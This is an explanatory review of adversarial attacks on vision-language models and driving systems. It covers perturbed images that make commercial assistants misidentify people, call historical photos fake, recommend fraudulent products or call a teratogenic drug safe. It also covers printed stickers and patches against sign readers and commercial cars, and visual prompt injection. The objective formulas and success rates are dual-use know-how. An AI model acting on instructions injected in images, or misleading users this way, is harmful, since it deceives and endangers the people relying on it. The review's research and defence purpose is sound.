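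To find the limits of the method, Zhang and colleagues imagine an adversary who can make a model perceive any picture in place of the one posted. This adversary still could not get a model with access to the news to say that a living person had died today, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But the adversary could post a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, make the model perceive a portrait of Musk instead, and ask who it is. In a test, Grok named Musk. That was correct for the portrait, but readers could see only the headline, so the answer falsely identified Musk as the dead billionaire.

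### Results on commercial models

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic, for a total of 40 answers per model. In another experiment, they altered photographs of ten public figures, each towards each of the other nine, for a total of 90 pairs. Both experiments used a budget of 8/255.

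| Model | Event judged fake | Chosen identity named | True identity missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to identify people | refuses to identify people |
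| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong verdict at least once in five attempts. Someone who can ask again or try several pictures therefore has a better chance of fooling a model than the averages suggest.

Some of the "fake" verdicts on the historical photographs may be a reaction to the noise rather than to the intended meaning. The photographs really had been altered, and a model that detected the noise could call one fake for that reason. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues showed models a portrait beside its altered version. The models identified them as two different people, but when asked which one had been manipulated, they picked the right one and pointed to visible noise. The published table also has no results for the unaltered photographs, so it does not show how often the models label genuine ones as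 fake.

In the identity experiment, noise alone might stop a model from recognising Shakira, but it would be very unlikely to make the model name Jackie Chan. Grok named the person the attacker had chosen in 49 of the 90 pairs, whereas picking at random among the other nine people would give about 10. The attack worked better when both people were of the same sex, but ten people are too few to say much about such patterns.

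Searching the web may not correct an assistant's mistake about an altered picture. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk when given an altered photograph of Donald Trump, and such results could seem to confirm the assistant's error.

The shopping tests come closest to ordinary fraud. Zhang and colleagues showed the models a $50 watch next to a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy, and all of them recommended the Casio. The researchers then altered the picture of the cheaper watch to push the models towards identifying it as a Rolex. A human shopper would still have seen a cheap watch, but all the models now recommended it. In another test, the researchers gave ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, a screenshot of Amazon search results with one product photo replaced by an altered picture of a watch made of candy. Atlas recommended it as "more premium"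 than the others.

A seller could also harm a competitor. With pixel changes limited to only 4/255, an altered picture of an Apple Watch led most models to prefer a cheaper Samsung that none of them had preferred before. The researchers chose the products by hand and gave single examples without success rates. These examples show that the attack can change a purchase recommendation, but not how often it would do so among thousands of listings.

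Zhang and colleagues also found that altered pictures often got past the content filters of commercial image services.

### Where the attack fails

Prominent text in a picture makes the attack much harder, probably because these models read text well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but failed when the question directed them to the text. For pictures of medicine boxes, they raised the limit on how much each pixel could change to 32/255, four times the usual amount. At that level, five models said every time they were asked that an acne drug was safe to take during pregnancy, although it can cause severe birth defects. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

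Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the perturbations may also leave patterns that an attentive person can see, especially in a large picture. Reducing the budget makes them fainter, but at 4/255 almost none of the identity attacks produced the chosen name. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that larger perturbations transfer better. To work on an unknown model, an attack seems to need changes large enough to carry some recognisable content.

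Long answers can expose the deception because, unlike one-line verdicts, they give users details to compare with the picture. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes, as the researchers intended, but praised their Air Jordan styling, though the pictured shoes had no brand. Asked about a common painkiller, it warned of harm to the baby and then explained at length the dangers of a different drug.

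The published success rates may understate the threat in one respect, because an attacker can test a picture on a private account and post it only if it works. He needs only one success. The rates don't show whether real attackers bother to alter pictures this way when simpler tricks are available.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

Companies have replaced most of these models since, and other researchers have tested some of the successors. They mostly use a captioning test, in which they alter a picture of one scene towards another, ask the model to describe it, and have a language model judge whether the description fits the target scene. The results are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, but they show how much depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues ran their own method and an earlier one, M-Attack, on the same six commercial models at two budgets:

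| Model | M-Attack, 8/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | Nie and colleagues, 8/255 | Nie and colleagues, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 16.0% | 29.1% | 52.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 4.0% | 42.8% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 21.0% | 38.2% | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 11.0% | 40.9% | 59.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.0% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 79.7% |
| Average | 12.2% | 39.7% | 47.7% | 81.4% |

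Kimi K2.5 would have seemed nearly immune if it had been tested only with M-Attack at the smaller budget. A low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Rankings are also unreliable, since Claude was the second most resistant of the six models to the stronger attack at 8/255 but not at 16/255.

The alterations affected answers to questions as well as captions. When Nie and colleagues asked the six models specific questions about the pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions.

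Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not reliably help the models resist altered pictures. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. Presumably, the extra reasoning starts from the same misreading of the picture and makes the answer more consistent with it.

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in November 2026, with a budget of 16/255 and the models using little or no reasoning. Their best attack succeeded on 36.8% of pictures with GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% with Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. On a different collection of photographs, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%, respectively. The attacks and pictures differed from those used to test GPT 5.4, so the drop from 77.2% for that model to 36.8%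 for GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become more robust. Only a test of both models on the same altered pictures could show that.

Shahgir and colleagues also reduced the computation the attack needs by training a small network to produce perturbations directly instead of searching afresh for each picture. On six open models, its perturbations succeeded 53.4% of the time, slightly more often than one of the leading search methods and with about 150 times less computation. When they halved the maximum perturbation to 8/255, the success rate of the strongest existing search method fell from 61.6% to 22.5%.

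### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

In the identity experiment, the models failed to identify the true person in 84% to 96% of pairs, but identified the person chosen by the attacker in only 22% to 54%. Researchers call an attack untargeted if it aims only to prevent the correct answer, and targeted if it aims to produce a chosen wrong one. An untargeted attack can succeed by moving the image's embedding almost anywhere else, whereas a targeted attack has to move it to a particular place.

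Untargeted attacks still succeed far more often than targeted ones when the attacker knows the encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models using the models' own encoders, so the attacks did not have to transfer from one model to another. They paired pictures at random, so a targeted attack might have to make a model mistake a dog in a meadow for a bedside lamp. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the targeted rate to 25% on Qwen but did not raise it on Phi. A product built on Phi-3.5-Vision could therefore look robust or vulnerable depending on whether its maker reported the targeted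 or the untargeted rate.

The gap is far larger when the attacker wants specific words. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) altered photographs to make open models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in answers to harmless questions. Across 6,615 pairs of answers, the alterations disturbed 66.4%, but only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained it word for word. Their method passes the phrase through a second network that partly erases it, so a method that preserves the phrase might succeed more often.

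For a content filter, the success rate of untargeted attacks is often the relevant one, because someone selling ivory only needs the model to label it as something else. A dishonest watch seller needs a targeted attack, but the target can be any expensive-looking watch.

### Why rule-breaking pictures transfer badly

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its own rules, for example by giving instructions for a crime. Researchers can make jailbreak pictures with the same gradient methods, but these seem to transfer less well than pictures that cause misrecognition. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their pictures always worked on the model they were made to attack, but almost never on any other. A picture made to attack eight models at once worked on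 all eight but failed on the rest, even those with the same image encoder.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak pictures transferred only between nearly identical models. When the models started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, the pictures raised a harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The researchers stress that their failure to find pictures that transfer more broadly does not prove that none exist.

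*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a change to an input can transfer between networks when a change to their internal representations does not. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes a score w · φ(x). A second network rotates both the representation and the weights in the same way, so it gives every input the same score as the first. Any change to the input then affects both scores equally. But a change d made directly to the representation moves the first score by w · d and the second by w · (Qd), where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and d is the most damaging change for the first network, the second score is equally likely to move in either direction. On average, it moves only about √(2/(πH)) times as far as the first, which is 1.2% as far for H = 4,096.

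In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, a component called an adapter converts the encoder's output into numbers that the language model can use. Although a picture is an input, which suggests that attacks using it should transfer, it therefore affects the language model more like a direct change to the model's internal representation than like text. Each adapter learns its own conversion, and after this step no two of the compared models represented the same pictures alike. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the adapter and optimised the numbers entering the language model directly, the jailbreaks did transfer.

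This suggests why misrecognition works better. If a perturbation makes the secret encoder give a cheap watch the embedding of a Rolex, that model's own adapter will convert the embedding as it would for a real Rolex, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the adapter. A jailbreak picture, by contrast, has to produce particular numbers in the adapter's output. The explanation is plausible but partly an inference, since Gupta and colleagues did not test misrecognition on commercial models. Their mathematical case is also idealised, and models that process pictures without a separate adapter may behave differently.

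Pictures that make a web-browsing agent carry out a chosen command show a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), perturbations made against Phi-3 Vision worked 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, but only 15% and 4.5% on two versions of LLaVA, a model from a different family. A public model is therefore a much better surrogate for attacking a company's product built on a lightly modified version of it than for attacking a model developed separately.

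## Can a printed sticker fool a camera, and does it fool cars on sale?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker prepared a file and the model received those pixels, changed at most by resizing or compression. A car's camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker has to change something in the scene, such as a road sign, without knowing exactly how the camera will record it. Researchers have shown since 2016 that printed patterns can still mislead a model when photographed. But when one group tested published attacks on four recent car models, nearly all the attacks failed.

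### What a print has to survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties of attacking a road sign. An approaching car photographs the sign from a constantly changing distance and angle, in varying light and weather, and perhaps with dirt on the lens. The attacker can't alter the background. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and it gets others slightly wrong. The change to the sign also can't be too faint for the camera to register.

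Distance alone removes most of the detail. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. A stop sign 76 cm across is about 253 pixels wide from 5 metres away, but about 32 from 40 metres. A mark one centimetre wide covers three pixels at 5 metres and less than half a pixel at 40, where it blends into its surroundings. An attacker who calculated a separate change for every pixel of the close-up would lose nearly all of that detail at the longer distance.

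Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did not try to allow for any of this. They altered photographs to mislead Inception v3, a public image classifier whose weights they had, and printed them on an office printer. Then they photographed the pages with a phone, indoors and from roughly straight ahead, and gave the new photos to the same classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each attack. The table shows the results for a budget of 16/255. The last column covers the images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and gives the share it got right again once they had been printed and photographed.

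| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

On photos of unaltered prints, the classifier scored between 71% and 80%. The attack that was most effective on digital files was the least effective on prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the searches with many steps find subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the printer and camera disturb, whereas the one-step attack makes a cruder change. They also showed some of the prints to a phone app that used a different model, and the app misidentified a picture of a washing machine.

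A later experiment with the same design was less favourable to the attacker. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary one-step and many-step perturbations stopped fooling the classifier once printed. The paper attributes this more to the printing than to the photography, so whether an attack that ignores the printer works seems to depend on the equipment. When the researchers instead calculated the loss from the classifier's outputs on real photographs of the printouts, its accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

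### Averaging over many views

Kurakin and colleagues had pointed the phone straight at the page, and other researchers soon reported that such attacks failed when the viewpoint changed. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic conditions, and two other groups responded with more robust attacks.

One answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of looking for a change that works in one picture, they looked for the change with the best average result over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation:

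maximise E_t[log P(y_target | t(x′))] − λ · E_t[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original colouring of an object and x′ is the altered one. Each t is a random view of the object, with its own distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise, and E_t is the average over these views. P is the probability the network gives to the label the attacker wants. The second term keeps the object looking normal by penalising d, the visible difference between the two versions in the same view, with weight λ.

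Suppose one pattern gives the target label 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 50% from both. Both patterns average 50%. But the average of the logarithms is −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so the formula favours the second, which works moderately well from both angles.

The program picks a few dozen random views at a time, computes how the colour of each point on the object's surface affects the network's output in each view, and adjusts the colours according to the average effect. An adjustment that helps from one angle but hurts from another largely cancels out.

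Athalye and colleagues tried this on ten computer models of objects, each with 20 randomly chosen target labels. On average, the network gave the target label in 83.4% of simulated views. They then had two objects, a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed in colour and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and "baseball" in ten. Unaltered prints of the two objects never fooled it. The attackers had the network's weights. They found that a change that works across a wider range of views generally has to be more visible.

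### Patches and stickers

If a physical attack has to be visible anyway, the attacker can stop trying to hide it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier give a chosen label to whatever scene it appears in. Such a confined, usually conspicuous pattern is called an adversarial patch. They averaged over the surroundings as well as the view:

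maximise E_(x,l,t)[log P(y_target | A(p, x, l, t))]

Operation A takes the patch p, turns or resizes it according to t, and pastes it into the photograph x at location l. Because the average covers many photographs, the finished patch does not depend on any one of them, and the attacker doesn't need to know where someone will use it. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

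Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that contains several things, so it learns to label whatever stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object. In their tests, a pasted picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They expected that a detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it separately, would still report the banana but also report a toaster next to it. The sticker also had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Defences at the time mostly dealt with faint changes, and guarantees against patches of limited size came later.

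Eykholt and colleagues had a harder task, because they wanted to change how a particular object was read without making passers-by suspicious. They put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over many views, but they included real photographs of signs as well as simulated ones, since a simulation might miss some physical effects. They also added a term to the formula to discourage colours that a printer can't reproduce.

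Their classifier read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they tried, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). Then they drove towards it at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. The margin was sometimes small. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit a score of 37% and the stop sign 31%. Another set of stickers fooled a second classifier in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

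These numbers became famous, but they don't measure how often a car would misread a sign. The researchers had built both classifiers themselves and knew their weights. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped more randomly, the first classifier gave the misreading they wanted 70% of the time, and the second 60%. A car must first use a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. Lu and colleagues made this objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but Eykholt's group soon extended its method to detectors.

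A patch can also hide a person from a detector. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes one about 40 cm square that someone could hold in front of their body. People are a harder target than stop signs because they differ in build, clothing and posture. The detector attacked, YOLOv2, proposes many boxes in each picture and gives each box one score for containing any object at all and others for what the object is. Lowering the any-object score worked best. When the researchers lowered a combination of that score and the score for "person", one patch came to look like a teddy bear, apparently because "teddy bear" was outscoring "person".

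With the best patch, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without one. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%, so covering part of the body explains only part of the effect. Thys and colleagues got these figures by pasting the patch into existing photographs. They showed the printed version only on video, where it seemed to work well if the person held it in the right position. The patch did not work well against detectors with a completely different design.

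Papers on road signs continue to report high success rates. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their patches to the edges of signs, where drivers are less likely to notice them, and reached success rates of up to 90% against research models. Such results show that a print can fool a camera connected to a network that the attacker knows or can imitate, but they don't show that it can fool a car maker's network.

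### Published attacks on four car models

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Each car used a camera to read signs and displayed them to the driver. The researchers did not disclose which result belongs to which car, partly because of an agreement with the manufacturers.

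Wang and colleagues chose attacks that hide a sign, because these most directly defeat the purpose of sign recognition. Three published methods seemed the most promising because they had already worked on models they weren't designed against. These were the detector version of Eykholt's attack, known as RP2, and two others called SIB and FTE. FTE had also fooled an unnamed commercial car. None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them. Against models with known weights, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying probably doesn't explain the later results.

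The researchers prepared each attack on two public detectors, which made six stickers for each type of sign. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. That made five sign-reading functions, and testing each with six stickers gave 30 combinations. They tried each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

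In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car showed the sign every time. In the other two it never did, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the average success rate against models the attacker hadn't used was 51.6% (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). FTE, which had the highest rate in those papers, failed on every car.

Both successes were against the stop-sign reader of the car that could read both types of sign. An RP2 sticker and a SIB sticker each hid the stop sign in three runs out of three. The other four stickers had no effect on the car's reading of stop signs, and none of the six affected its reading of speed limits. A low average success rate can therefore mask a serious weakness in one product. RP2 did far better against this stop-sign reader than against the research models in its own paper. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to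 the manufacturer. They speculate that car makers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms, which could make a sign easier to hide.

The 6.67% is a share of the combinations that the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to the risk to a random car. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that is the combined market share of five whole brands. They tested only one model from each of four of those brands, so the true share is probably smaller.

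### A car that remembers signs

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign that was no longer there. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically retains an object for no more than about three seconds. These cars apparently stored the sign with its location and discarded it only after passing that point. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

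It makes good sense as engineering, since a truck might block the view of a stop sign just before the junction. It also has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a real sign, the sticker must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. A false sign needs to succeed only once. If f_i is the chance that the sticker hides the sign at moment i, and g_i is the chance that a false sign registers at that moment, then over m independent moments:

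chance that the real sign stays hidden = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

chance that the false sign appears = 1 − (1 − g_1) × (1 − g_2) × … × (1 − g_m)

Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign with 90% success at each moment, and a false sign registers with only 10% success at each.

| | 1 moment | 5 moments | 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign stays hidden | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| False sign appears | 10% | 41% | 88% |

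The hiding attack seems nine times as good as the false sign at a single moment, but over 20 moments the false sign is about seven times as likely to succeed. Most earlier papers averaged the success rate over frames or distances, which amounts to looking only at the first column.

Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors, at distances of up to 30 metres, against detectors whose weights the attacker knew. They then calculated how the attacks would fare against a system with this kind of memory, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

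| Attack | Average success over distances | Calculated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack can fail because it works poorly over one range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames from less than 5 metres away but in only 3% of frames from between 15 and 20 metres, where a car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have registered it.

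The formulas probably exaggerate the effect, because the moments aren't independent. A sticker that works from 20 metres away is likely to work from 19 metres too. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, the chances would stay at 90% and 10% however long the sticker was in view. The real chances are presumably somewhere between those and the calculated figures.

Memory also can't fully explain why the stickers failed. The one car that had no memory for signs resisted all six stickers, and the car with the vulnerable stop-sign reader did have one. If memory protected these cars, one would expect the reverse. Four cars are too few to rule out that memory helped, but some of the stickers must have failed because they didn't transfer to the manufacturer's network.

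The slow speed of the test may also have mattered. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 mph. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so the same stickers would have to fool it for less time and might work better on a real road. But they might also work worse, because they would have to fool a camera on a faster-moving car and in worse light than a sunny afternoon.

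### False signs and false distances

If memory favours false signs, they should fool real cars more easily, and a later test on commercial cars supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers used a text-to-image model to create patterns that a car would mistake for a sign. They drove cars from two leading brands past the patterns ten times for each scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs. The car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing in 97% of runs overall.

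This is much stronger evidence of a practical weakness than a result on a research model. But success meant only that a sign appeared on the display, not that the car braked. A vandal could also put up an ordinary printed speed limit sign by the road, and the car would presumably read it. The adversarial version helps the attacker only if people don't recognise it as a sign.

Some patterns can mislead a car about where an object is, whatever the car takes it to be. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black and white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Many machines judge distance with two cameras side by side, by finding the same point in both pictures and measuring how far it has shifted between them:

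distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

If two cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 25 pixels between their pictures means that the obstacle is 20 metres away. If the obstacle has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. It then measures a shift of 15 or 35 pixels and puts the obstacle at 33 or 14 metres. This ambiguity comes from the geometry, so it can arise without a learned model. The Florida researchers found that repeated patterns also interfere with AI models that estimate distance.

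### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the road and recommend what to do. The recent attacks on these systems took place in simulators and on recorded footage, so they provide more evidence about the models than about cars.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches against three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. They designed patches for each model using only its answers, then tried each patch on all three. In one scene, a simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on. In the other, the car was travelling at 85 km/h, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make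 the model steer right, towards a barrier.

Patches were 73% to 91% as successful on a model they were not designed for as on the original one. Transferred patches produced the unsafe recommendation in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames during the critical part of the approach. The two models that behaved most alike use related image encoders, which fits the explanation for why altered files transfer between commercial models.

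As with road signs, the danger depends on how the car combines its camera frames. If it goes by the majority of frames, a patch that misleads the model in two thirds of them would usually fool it. A system that brakes whenever a few frames show a pedestrian would be harder to fool, but it would probably also brake needlessly more often.

Recorded images give the attacker a different set of advantages. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe a competition in which 54 teams attacked driving models through pictures from six cameras around a car. The teams could alter all six pictures digitally and add text to the questions put to the model. The organisers scored each answer as follows:

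score = (100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99^(number of added characters)

An attack earns 76 points if the model's answer is rated 20 out of 100 for correctness and the altered pictures have a similarity of 0.95 to the originals and no added text. In the first round, against a model that everyone could study, the best team scored 56.8. The second round used new scenes and averaged the results over that model and a hidden one, and the best score was 76.6. These scores are not success rates, and they include mistakes that the model would have made on the original pictures. The winning team blurred parts of the images and added characters as distractions, exploiting the models' sensitivity to text. A sign with a written command can exploit the same sensitivity.

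Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered recorded driving videos instead. They used a public video encoder as the surrogate and concentrated the changes on moving objects. On one collection of videos, the attack succeeded 71% of the time on Video-LLaVA, 84% on Qwen2.5-VL and 46% on Dolphins, and on another, 83%, 97% and 47%. The researchers measured the change in a model's answer by how few words it shared with the comparison text. This test is loose because a model can describe the same scene correctly in different words.

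Dolphins, which was designed for driving, was the most resistant of the three models in this study but the most vulnerable to transferred patches in the CARLA experiments. The comparison models and attacks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but either result alone would give a buyer the wrong idea of how robust Dolphins is in general.

Digital changes to a whole picture can also do far more harm than a patch that someone could put up. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test attacks on planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Patches reduced the performance of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, while digital attacks degraded it substantially. According to the paper, patches had little effect because of the restrictions on a patch that has to work in every scene, so the result is not evidence that the planner is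 robust.

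## What happens when a model obeys writing inside a picture?

Writing in a picture can mislead a model without any calculated change to the pixels. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model, as long as the target model can read text. The model may accept a label as a correct description of the object it is stuck to, or it may treat the words as an instruction from its user and carry it out.

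### The apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and showed it to CLIP, which classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

The mistake follows from how CLIP classifies pictures. It compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest. Words on packages and shop signs often appear in the picture's caption too, so reading them helped CLIP match pictures with captions during training. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. A label can therefore move the picture's embedding closer to that of the word written on it.

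CLIP can only score phrases, so it did not obey the label. A VLM can also follow instructions, which makes the same sensitivity to text more dangerous. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a model's input to override its intended instructions. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the attack direct if the attacker's instructions are in the prompt, and indirect if they are in outside content that the model processes later, such as a web page. In visual prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in an image.

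Liu and Lao trace the study of indirect injection to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. In the same year, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made image perturbations that acted as instructions to two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Bailey and colleagues then controlled LLaVA's behaviour with "image hijacks", which worked at least 80% of the time. Both attacks required gradients. An attacker can write plain text in a picture without them, but people can see the text unless it is very faint or small, or appears only after the system resizes the picture.

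### One sequence for the picture and the question

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, describe how a typical VLM combines its inputs. Once the encoder and the adapter have turned the picture into vectors v, in the same format as the vectors p of the user's text, the model joins the two into one sequence:

e = (v_1, …, v_m, p_1, …, p_n)

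It produces its answer y one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the whole sequence and on the pieces before it:

P(y | e) = P(y_1 | e) × P(y_2 | y_1, e) × P(y_3 | y_1, y_2, e) × …

Nothing in this formula makes p a command and v only evidence. Developers mark where the user's text begins and where the picture is, and they can train a model to give more weight to one than the other. But this weighting is only a learned tendency, and no separate program enforces it. Training also rewards the model for following instructions, and an instruction in a picture can end up with much the same internal representation as one the user typed.

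Databases once had a similar problem, when websites pasted a visitor's text into a command and the database ran any commands the text contained. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be solved as completely, because language models do not distinguish data from instructions.

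Ignoring all writing in pictures would make a VLM much less useful. Someone who photographs a tax form and asks for help with it wants the model to follow the printed directions.

Yang and colleagues showed that a picture can change how a model interprets the user's question. They altered only the picture and tried to make the model carry out a different task. They succeeded 66.4% of the time on models whose weights the attack did not use, compared with an average of 17.3% for four earlier methods. The attack worked best when they calculated the perturbation from the language model's middle layers, where the model combines the picture with the question. However, they assumed the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask.

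### Reading, answering and acting

Studies often report an attack as successful if the model reads the text in a picture, changes its answer, or does what the attacker wanted. The rates of these outcomes can be very different, since a model may read the text without changing its answer, or change its answer without doing what the attacker wanted.

Liu and Lao's invisible perturbations often disturbed an answer but rarely produced the chosen phrase. Their overall figures obscure a difference between the models, because one of the four, BLIP-2, gave the same answers to the original and altered pictures in all 2,205 comparisons. The second column of figures excludes BLIP-2.

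| Effect on the answer | All four models | Without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording clearly different | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Content substantially different, according to a language model | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Anything related to the attacker's phrase | 0.76% | 1.13% |
| The phrase itself or a close equivalent | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| The phrase word for word | 0.03% | 0.05% |

About 60 answers changed substantially for every one that contained anything related to the phrase. Of those related answers, only one in 25 contained the exact phrase. Substantial changes may be enough for an attacker who wants to make a model useless, but one who wants it to recommend a particular web address needs the exact phrase.

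Liu and Lao say that the successes cluster on screenshots and documents, where an answer is likely to contain web addresses or account details anyway. This holds for the clearest cases, the two word-for-word successes, which both put a web address into the description of a screenshot of computer code. But when anything related to the phrase counts as a success, the rates were practically the same, at 0.77% on the four screenshots and documents and 0.74% on the three ordinary photographs.

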